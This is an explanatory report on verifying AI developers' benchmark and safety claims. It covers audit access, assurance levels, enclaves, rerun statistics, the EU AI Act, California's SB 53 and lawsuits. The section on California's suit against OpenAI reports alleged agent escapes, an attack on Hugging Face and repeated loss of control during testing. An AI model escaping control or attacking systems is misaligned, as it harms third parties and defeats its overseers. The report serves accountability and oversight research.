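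Rerunning tests can be expensive. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to get a single ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6 Astra in its standard harness, and a system card can contain dozens of results. Sampling reduces the expense, as rerunning 59 of 500 similar tasks costs about 12 per cent as much as a full run. Marking saved outputs again is usually cheaper still, because the model doesn't have to regenerate them.

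### Runs missing from the records

A developer could run a benchmark ten times and publish only the best result, and a check of that run would not reveal the other nine. The run's records would be accurate, the score would follow from them, and most of the sampled tasks would give the same result when rerun. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will on average be about three points above the model's average. A rerun of 59 tasks is too small to detect that difference. The same omission does more damage in red teaming, where a developer could hold ten exercises and report only the one in which nobody broke the safeguards.

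To detect omitted runs, an auditor needs a list in which the developer included every run before knowing its result. Before each run, the developer would enter the checkpoint, benchmark, settings and planned number of attempts, and send the entry or its hash to an outside party that records the time. Each entry would later need a result or a reason for not having one, such as a server failure. If run 14 is in the system card and runs 9 to 13 used the same benchmark and checkpoint, the auditor can ask for the results of those five runs.

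A list that the developer compiled afterwards would be much weaker, because it could leave out the disappointing runs.

Developers also run many tests during training that they never mean to publish, and explaining each one would be a burden. They could label each run in advance as exploratory or intended for publication, and publish results only from the second group. If an exploratory run gave a good result, they would then have to run the test again before a result could appear in a system card.

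A developer could still run a test without listing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's reports with its use of computing power, which they call compute accounting. If the servers did far more work than the listed runs require, something is missing from the list. This comparison is technically difficult, and a benchmark run is easy to hide because it uses far less computing than training a model. But the employees who ran the test would know about it, and Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels and financial rewards for whistleblowers.

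### What each kind of access can test

Records are only part of what an auditor may need. Different claims call for different access:

| Access | Claims an outsider can test | What the outsider still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the current product scores, and how often it refuses harmful requests | Whether an earlier or internal version did better |
| Fixed checkpoint | Whether the version that the developer tested performs as reported | How the developer ran its own test |
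| Version without safeguards | How dangerous the model's abilities are, and whether it refuses without outside help | Whether the developer's own findings were complete |
| Test logs | Whether the published score follows from the records, and which tasks or runs the developer dropped | Whether tests took place outside the logs |
| Model weights and staff | Whether the tested and released files match, whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and who chose the settings | Whether the company is concealing other models or records |

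An outside tester can dispute a claim about what customers can buy using only the public product. If Epoch had had access to the checkpoint behind OpenAI's FrontierMath claim for o3, it could also have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the settings.

SecureBio needed versions without some or all of the safeguards to find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals.

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An auditor who has only the logs can recompute a score but cannot rerun a task. Access to only the version of the model without safeguards lets a tester measure its abilities, but not find out how many unfavourable results the developer discarded.

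Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, matters most for checking claims that the model *cannot* do something. Sol's failure on the Zero Energy network could mean that the model lacked the ability or that the testers had failed to bring it out. An auditor with the weights could train the model further on similar tasks and see whether it then succeeds. Failure after that training would not prove that the model lacks the ability, but it would rule out more explanations than repeated prompting does.

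An auditor with deep access can still examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where the auditor checks a company's best-known model but not a riskier internal one. They also describe "configuration drift", where a change to a filter, tool or setting makes a finding out of date even though the checkpoint is the same. They therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding applies to, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

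### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's 2024 AI Act now gives regulators a right to most of this access. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the law if the documents the Office has requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the law's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

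The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission may request:

- the model's weights and source code
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- any level of access that the developer's own employees have

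The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Without those logs, the developer could not see the test questions and train its next model on them.

This list covers the model and the systems around it but omits records of past tests. The AI Office can demand those separately under Article 91, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as a power to require technical documentation, model reports and other compliance materials. To check a published safety result, the Office could request the test records under Article 91, recompute the score, and then rerun a sample of the tests on the model under Article 92.

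The AI Office's power under Article 92 of the AI Act has a limited purpose, as does researchers' access under the DSA. A developer's claim that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons bears directly on systemic risk, but an inflated score on a mathematics benchmark might not, and the Office would then have to connect the score with some duty under the Act. Article 92 and its implementing regulation also do not let outside researchers apply for their own access, as vetted researchers can under the DSA.

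#### Trade secrets and the choice of experts

Model weights and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The regulation therefore requires the experts to commit to confidentiality and maintain security measures, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may disclose business secrets from the documents it obtains only under specified conditions. The public might therefore learn that a result was wrong without seeing the evidence.

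The Commission, not the developer, chooses the expert, though the developer can submit reasons for doubting an expert's independence or qualifications. When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

That rule requires the Commission to take such contracts into account, but does not automatically exclude anyone who has them. A strict reading would rule out many of the most experienced testers. Irregular, for instance, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models was small, and that the pool of qualified outside evaluators was "thinner still". The same article cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models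 by 2030. The Office could not repeat every result in every system card even if the law allowed it, so it will have to choose which claims to check.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how hard the auditor looked. The DSA asks every auditor for "reasonable assurance", yet the audits of X's transparency reports involved little testing of the numbers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie the confidence that an auditor may express to the access and time behind it:

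| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions through a programming interface, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
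| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting of favourable results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, detailed logs, any staff member or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring systems or the hardware |
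| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all systems, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody yet knows about |

The two checks of test records correspond to AAL-2, whose methods include reproducing a sample of internal evaluations to confirm that the company ran them as described. An AAL-2 auditor can also catch selective reporting if the discarded runs are in the logs. Only AAL-4 is meant to find small runs that the company kept out of its logs, such as a secretly repeated benchmark.

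Some existing work falls between levels. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in involved logs and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They saw more than an AAL-1 label would suggest, but could not verify as much as AAL-2 implies.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable class of models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

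They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. OpenAI or Google could easily afford this, but a university group that releases a small model could not. This is one reason to reserve the deeper audits for the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

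Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good justification, so a developer could not avoid a bad finding just by withholding its logs. This is already established practice in financial auditing, but DSA auditors more often gave no conclusion when they lacked evidence, as FTI did over X's handling of notices.

### The auditors promised to the White House

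In the United States, the leading developers have voluntarily committed to outside audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company leaders and President Trump agreed in September 2026 on a four-point plan that included independent evaluation and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the administration did not announce a way to enforce it.

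The plan had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies that had signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company promised to have an outside auditor and an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

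A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Monitoring model safety also doesn't have to include checking published results. An auditor might review how a company responds to incidents without recomputing any score from its system card.

Two people in the auditing business have criticised the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the agreement does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on safety controls it helped to design. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that credible standards would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest in stricter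 qualifications, which would favour established firms, but their argument is sound. X's replacement of a critical DSA auditor illustrates the problem.

To make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. For AAL-3, they also require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. They propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The commitments that the White House announced in December include none of these.

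### Keeping test questions and models secret

Independent evaluators also keep some information secret. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private so that developers cannot train models on them. For this reason, it would not run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 while Anthropic was keeping users' prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the puzzles.

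Anthropic could have exempted ARC Prize from logging by contract, but ARC Prize would then have had to trust that Anthropic kept no copy. Unlike a private evaluator, the European Commission can order a developer to turn off such logging.

Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath show that even a benchmark's own creators can overlook many errors. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could review a sample of the questions.

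#### Secure computing environments

A more ambitious remedy lets the evaluator test the model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Some processors can create a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. A test inside one could work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
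2. The processor produces a signed statement, called an attestation, which identifies the program that is running in the enclave.
3. After checking the attestation, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results, along with the hashes of the model and the questions.

ARC Prize would keep its puzzles private and Anthropic its weights, and both would know which checkpoint produced the score. Anthropic also could not watch the test and adjust the model to it.

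So far such tests have been small. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which makes software for working with private data, tried this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The test ran on enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips and used only small systems that were not in commercial use. A leading model needs many processors working together, and an agent task may also need internet access or a separate computer. Each of these adds another way for information to leak.

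Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people with physical access to the machine. An enclave's attestation shows only that a particular program ran. If IQuestLab had tested its coding model inside an enclave, the attestation would have been valid even though the test environment contained the answers.

Less technical arrangements are available now. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on computers that the developer monitors, or a few members of the audit team can see the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies use similar "clean teams" to examine each other's secrets before a merger. These methods protect the developer's information better than the evaluator's, because the evaluator's questions would pass through the developer's machines.

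#### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could in principle replace some of the trust in hardware. The simplest tool is the hash. If every entry in the list of runs includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting run 9 changes the hash stored in run 10 and every hash after it. An outsider who saved a recent hash would notice the deletion. Developers could easily do this today, but it protects only the runs that they enter in the list.

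With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would publish the hash of its model, run the test, and produce a mathematical proof that a model with that hash gave the recorded answers. Anyone could verify the proof without seeing the weights. The main obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computing than the test itself, which makes it impractical for long runs of the largest models. The proof also covers only the calculation, so a developer could prove that its model scored 80 per cent and still have chosen the best of ten runs, used a faulty grader or trained the model on the questions.

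Brundage and colleagues reserve cryptographic records of how a company trained and ran its models for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Even at the highest level, they accept that an unknown flaw in a well-studied algorithm could defeat the check. That risk has become less remote. At the White House meeting in December, participants also discussed weaknesses that AI companies had recently discovered in cryptography, although the government judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

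## Telling misreporting from a measurement difference

Suppose a developer reports that its Model B solved 180 of a benchmark's 200 programming tasks, or 90 per cent. An outsider runs the benchmark and Model B solves 164, or 82 per cent. The gap has at least five possible explanations:

- *Honest difference*: the testers used different conditions, which the developer disclosed, or the gap is due to chance.
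- *Undisclosed setting*: the developer's score is real, but readers could not know about a setting that raised it.
- *Selective reporting*: the score is real, but the developer left out other results that would change a reader's view of the model.
- *Careless error*: the score is wrong because of a mistake that nobody caught.
- *False figure*: the score is wrong, and the developer knew this or did not care.

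Careless errors and false figures are both misreporting, because the published number is wrong. An undisclosed setting or a selective report is misreporting if it misleads readers, which depends on how much the setting or selection changes the result.

A checker can narrow down the explanation for a discrepancy by asking seven questions in order. The checker can answer the first four with only published information and access to the model, but needs the developer's records to answer the fifth.

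| Question | What "yes" supports | What "no" supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the gap larger than chance would usually produce? | Something besides chance probably contributed | Chance may explain it, though a small inflation could go unnoticed |
| 2. Did both testers use the same checkpoint, task set, settings and scoring rule? | An error or selective reporting | Both scores may be right |
| 3. Does the gap close under the developer's settings? | The settings are enough to explain it | Another difference, or a mistake by either tester |
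| 4. Did the developer disclose those settings with the claim? | Honest difference | Undisclosed setting |
| 5. Do the developer's own records yield the published figure? | A real score, though other runs may be missing | Careless error or false figure |
| 6. Do the developer's errors across many claims mostly favour it? | Biased checking, and possibly intent | Ordinary carelessness |
| 7. Did the developer correct the figure openly once someone questioned it? | Careless error, weakly | Willingness to mislead, if the developer had seen the evidence |

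### Ruling out chance

The two testers together recorded 344 successes in 400 attempts, or 86 per cent. If the scores are independent, the z-test gives:

*z = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ √(0.86 × 0.14 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 2.3*

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2 per cent of the time.

This formula suits testers who each drew 200 tasks from a larger pool. If both used the same 200 tasks and the developer publishes its result for each one, the outsider can count the tasks whose result changed. At one extreme, 16 tasks went from pass to fail and none went from fail to pass, so z is 4 (16 ÷ √16). At the other, 36 went from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass, so z is 2.1 (16 ÷ √56). The gap is statistically significant in both cases.

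A significant gap means less if the outsider has checked many claims. Among 20 honest claims, one will on average cross the 5 per cent threshold by chance, and the probability that at least one will is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). An outsider who checked 20 claims and publicised only the gap for Model B would also be reporting selectively. One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of claims. With 20 claims, a gap would need a z of about 3.0, and Model B's would not be significant.

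Many accusations can be wrong even when most flagged gaps look convincing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 published scores are 8 points too high and the other 950 are correct. Outsiders check each score on 200 tasks, under the developer's conditions, and get results similar to Model B's. They would find a significant gap in the developer's favour for about 32 of the inflated scores and about 24 of the correct ones. If they accused every developer with such a gap, more than two in five accusations would be wrong.

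Repeating the test removes part of this uncertainty. If the outsider runs the benchmark five more times and Model B again averages 82 per cent, bad luck in the outsider's first run no longer explains the gap. But the developer's 90 per cent may still come from a single lucky run, so the developer would need to repeat its test too.

### Matching the conditions

Suppose the gap persists. The developer confirms that it released the checkpoint it tested, and both testers used the same tasks and grading program. But the developer let Model B use up to 200,000 tokens per task, while the outsider allowed 50,000.

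An outsider's result does not test a developer's claim if the two evaluated different checkpoints. This problem arose with OpenAI's claim that o3 scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath. When a developer will not identify the checkpoint it tested, it is fair to treat its claim as unconfirmed.

The outsider now reruns the test with 200,000 tokens. If Model B solves 178 tasks (89 per cent), the remaining gap has a z of 0.3, so the token limit is enough to explain the original difference. If it solves 166 (83 per cent), the gap of 7 points has a z of 2.0, and something else probably contributed. A score of 86 per cent would be inconclusive, because it is not significantly below 90 or above 82, and the outsider would need more tasks or more runs.

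A match shows that Model B can reach about 90 per cent under those settings, but it does not prove that the developer used them. The evidence is stronger if the developer names its settings before the outsider reruns the test. An outsider who tries 20 combinations of prompt, harness and token limit may reach 90 per cent with one of them by chance.

A remaining gap can also be the outsider's fault, so they should check for empty answers, failed requests and tasks that timed out before suspecting the developer.

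### What readers could have known

If the developer stated the 200,000-token limit beside its score, or in a note cited with the score, the gap is an honest measurement difference. If it didn't disclose the limit anywhere, the score was real but readers could not interpret it. A practical test is whether a competent outsider could have chosen the right settings from what the developer published with the claim.

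Disclosure matters most when the developer compares its model with another. Suppose a rival scores 85 per cent with 50,000 tokens. Model B is five points ahead on the developer's chart but three points behind under the same token limit. Disclosing only Model B's limit would not be enough, because readers would probably assume the rival had the same limit. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its older model on ARC-AGI-3 had this weakness.

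### What the developer's records can settle

If Model B still scores 82 per cent under the developer's settings, an auditor with a record of each attempt can recount the passes and mark the saved answers again.

If the records contain 180 valid passes, the published score is real and the auditor has to look for another explanation for the difference. The developer may have published its best run, or the test environment may have contained the answers, as IQuest-Coder's did.

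If the records contain only 164 passes, the published figure is wrong, but the auditor still does not know why. It may be a careless error: perhaps 16 tasks crashed and the program that summarised the results counted them as passes. If messages show that an employee reported 164 passes to the person who then wrote "90 per cent", deliberate misreporting is much more likely. Drafts, edit histories and interviews can also help establish what people knew. Yann LeCun's remark that Meta's team "fudged" its Llama 4 results was evidence of this kind, though he did not identify the scores concerned.

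### Patterns and corrections

An auditor can infer little about a developer's motives from one wrong figure, so the auditor should check the developer's other claims. Suppose the auditor finds 20 wrong figures and 15 of them favour the developer. If errors were equally likely in either direction, 15 or more would favour the developer only about 2 per cent of the time.

Such a pattern can arise without dishonesty. If staff expect Model B to score 85 per cent and it scores 70, they will probably look for a fault and fix it. If a different fault raises the score to 90, they may publish the result without looking for a fault. The mistakes that survive will then mostly favour the developer. The developer is still responsible for checking good results less carefully than bad ones.

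The auditor also has to separate errors from favourable settings. A developer that tunes its harness to its own model will tend to report higher scores than outsiders do on every benchmark, even if it makes no mistakes. The size of the errors matters too, because fifteen errors that each add a tenth of a point inflate a model's results less than one error that adds eight points.

A developer that made a careless error should respond to questions about its score with an open correction that gives the old figure, the new one, the date and the cause. A developer that knowingly published a false figure would have the same reason to issue a correction after being caught, so a correction does not show that the error was careless. A refusal to correct the score can be more revealing, because a developer that keeps advertising 90 per cent after seeing that its own records yield 82 per cent is doing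 so deliberately, whatever caused the original mistake.

### How true scores can mislead

Checking every published number can miss selective reporting. If Model B's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer that publishes only the best of five runs will on average report a score 1.7 points above the model's mean (1.16 × 1.5).

A 1.7-point advantage could turn a tie with a rival into an apparent lead, but it cannot explain Model B's eight-point gap. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about one run in 20 million would be at least eight points above the mean.

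Choosing which benchmarks to publish can mislead readers much more. Suppose Model B and a rival have the same average score across 20 benchmarks, but Model B leads by five points on ten of them and trails by five on the rest. If Model B's developer publishes only the ten where it leads, the model will look five points better than its rival. An outsider who reruns those ten benchmarks will confirm all the scores.

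Developers differ widely in the benchmarks they highlight. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 per cent) appeared for only one model. The most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5 per cent.

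Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7 per cent of the announcements featuring it described it that way. xAI labelled it "coding" in one announcement and "cost-efficient intelligence" in another. A reader could take the same result as evidence of two different abilities.

Developers can also leave known faults in a test out of their reports. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 per cent of the text-only questions it reviewed. More than 60 per cent of the benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that review.

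Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their data show that readers can rarely compare models across announcements, but not that developers hid bad results, because the study left out the longer technical documents in which developers may report more scores. A developer may also use a benchmark that appears only once because it suits an unusual model.

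Developers can also have ordinary reasons to drop a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU and MATH-500. The best models already score near the maximum on these older tests, so the results would add little information. The paper therefore does not treat a missing score as evidence of poor performance, but it adds that developers may also omit tests because of cost or strategy.

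An outsider can check for selective reporting by running the tests that a developer highlighted for its previous model but dropped for the new one. If the new model does badly on several of them, selective reporting becomes more plausible. Proving it would require internal results showing that the developer knew about the poor scores when it chose what to publish.

### False and misleading statements under SB 53

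California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) prohibits some kinds of misreporting by "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and may not make such statements about whether they follow it.

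*SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

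Model B's programming score would probably fall outside this definition. But suppose the 200 tasks were requests for help with biological weapons, and the developer reported that Model B refused 90 per cent of them. The outsider's 82 per cent would mean that Model B failed to refuse 36 requests instead of 20. The same eight-point gap would nearly double the number of failures, and the claim would now be about managing a catastrophic risk.

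The prohibition does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A careless error could therefore break the law. For example, a developer might sincerely believe its refusal rate was 90 per cent, but the statement might not be reasonable if the developer never compared the figure with its records. Failing to disclose a setting or choosing runs selectively could also break the law, because the prohibition covers misleading statements as well as false ones.

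Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but this section sets no penalty for them.

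To answer opponents' concerns, legislators added the good-faith exception to the bill, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting developers to disclose evidence while giving government the power to verify it. It also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. Without routine audits, the Attorney General would need a whistleblower, an outside test or an investigation to learn that Model B's records yield 82 per cent.

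An early allegation under SB 53 concerned a safety framework, not a test score. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Ambiguous wording makes the law harder to enforce, because a developer that follows one reasonable reading has a good argument that it claimed compliance in good faith.

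### Misleading information under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that fails to give the AI Office accurate information on request can be fined for that alone, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Article 101 of the Act covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether the developer supplied it intentionally or negligently.

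If Model B's developer gave the AI Office the wrong score in response to such a request, it could be fined even if the error was merely careless. This rule would not apply if the developer published the same score in a launch post. A developer could also be fined for an incomplete answer, such as disclosing only its best run when the Office had asked for all five.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

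The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice, and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The dialogues let a developer correct an honest mistake before facing a fine, but the public may never learn about errors resolved privately. The Commission has also created a secure channel for people who work with developers to report violations (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Their reports could provide evidence of what staff knew, which rerunning a benchmark cannot.

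By early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appeared to have publicly penalised a developer for misreporting an evaluation result. A closer precedent is Germany's €2 million fine against Facebook in 2019 for leaving complaints made through one channel out of its published figures.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving its agents. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public, but its introduction focuses on the company's promises about safeguards and does not challenge any benchmark or red-teaming score.

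California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack.

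*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. That does not answer the allegation about OpenAI's assurances, because other developers' difficulties do not affect whether OpenAI described its own safeguards accurately.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is not limited to catastrophic risk. To show that a statement was deceptive under it, the state generally has to prove that the statement was likely to mislead the public, but not that the company intended to mislead. Those differences may explain Bonta's choice of laws, though he might have had other reasons.

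Checking an assurance about monitoring, like checking a score, requires the exact claim and the records behind it. OpenAI says its monitoring tool flagged some of the agents' earlier activity, but its staff saw no need to stop the run. If OpenAI promised only to monitor its tests, the promise may have been true, but this episode is evidence against any promise to detect and stop dangerous behaviour.

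The records are part of the dispute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. He says the company answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These allegations are not court findings, but they illustrate how hard it can be to establish what a company knew, even with legal powers to demand evidence.

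### Whether intent should matter

Some laws focus on how a statement affects its audience and others on what the speaker knew, and a state can use both in one case. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Fraud generally requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, but a deceptive practices claim usually does not.

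The main argument for judging only the effect is that a careless error can harm readers as much as a lie. A customer who buys Model B because of its 90 per cent score gets the same model whether the score was a mistake or a lie. Intent is also hard to prove when most of the evidence is inside the company. If only deliberate falsehoods counted, a developer might be safer never checking its results. The EU's rules for platform auditors avoid this problem by treating an error as a misstatement, intentional or not.

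The argument for considering intent is that honest testers will sometimes disagree. A developer that publishes 60 honest results should expect about three to differ significantly from an outsider's by chance. If each disagreement could lead to a fine, the developer might publish only what the law requires. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and results, but much of what they publish about their models' other abilities is voluntary. Penalizing honest mistakes could therefore leave outsiders with fewer claims to check.

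This objection is weaker if the law penalises misleading statements rather than gaps between scores. An honest score reported with its settings and standard error is not misleading just because someone else gets a different result. The objection is stronger for careless errors, which can happen even in a well-run company.

Intent also matters for judging a developer's other results. If a faulty program counted crashes as passes, the auditor can find the scores that depended on that program and recalculate them. If the developer knowingly published a false score, readers have reason to doubt even results from unrelated tests, especially those that outsiders cannot repeat.

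The law could use both standards, requiring a developer to correct any materially misleading result, whatever caused it, and basing the size of any fine on whether the developer had been careful, careless or dishonest. SB 53 does not separate the two this way, because its ban does not cover a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. But a developer that repeated the 90 per cent figure after finding only 164 passes in its records would struggle to argue that the new statement was reasonable.
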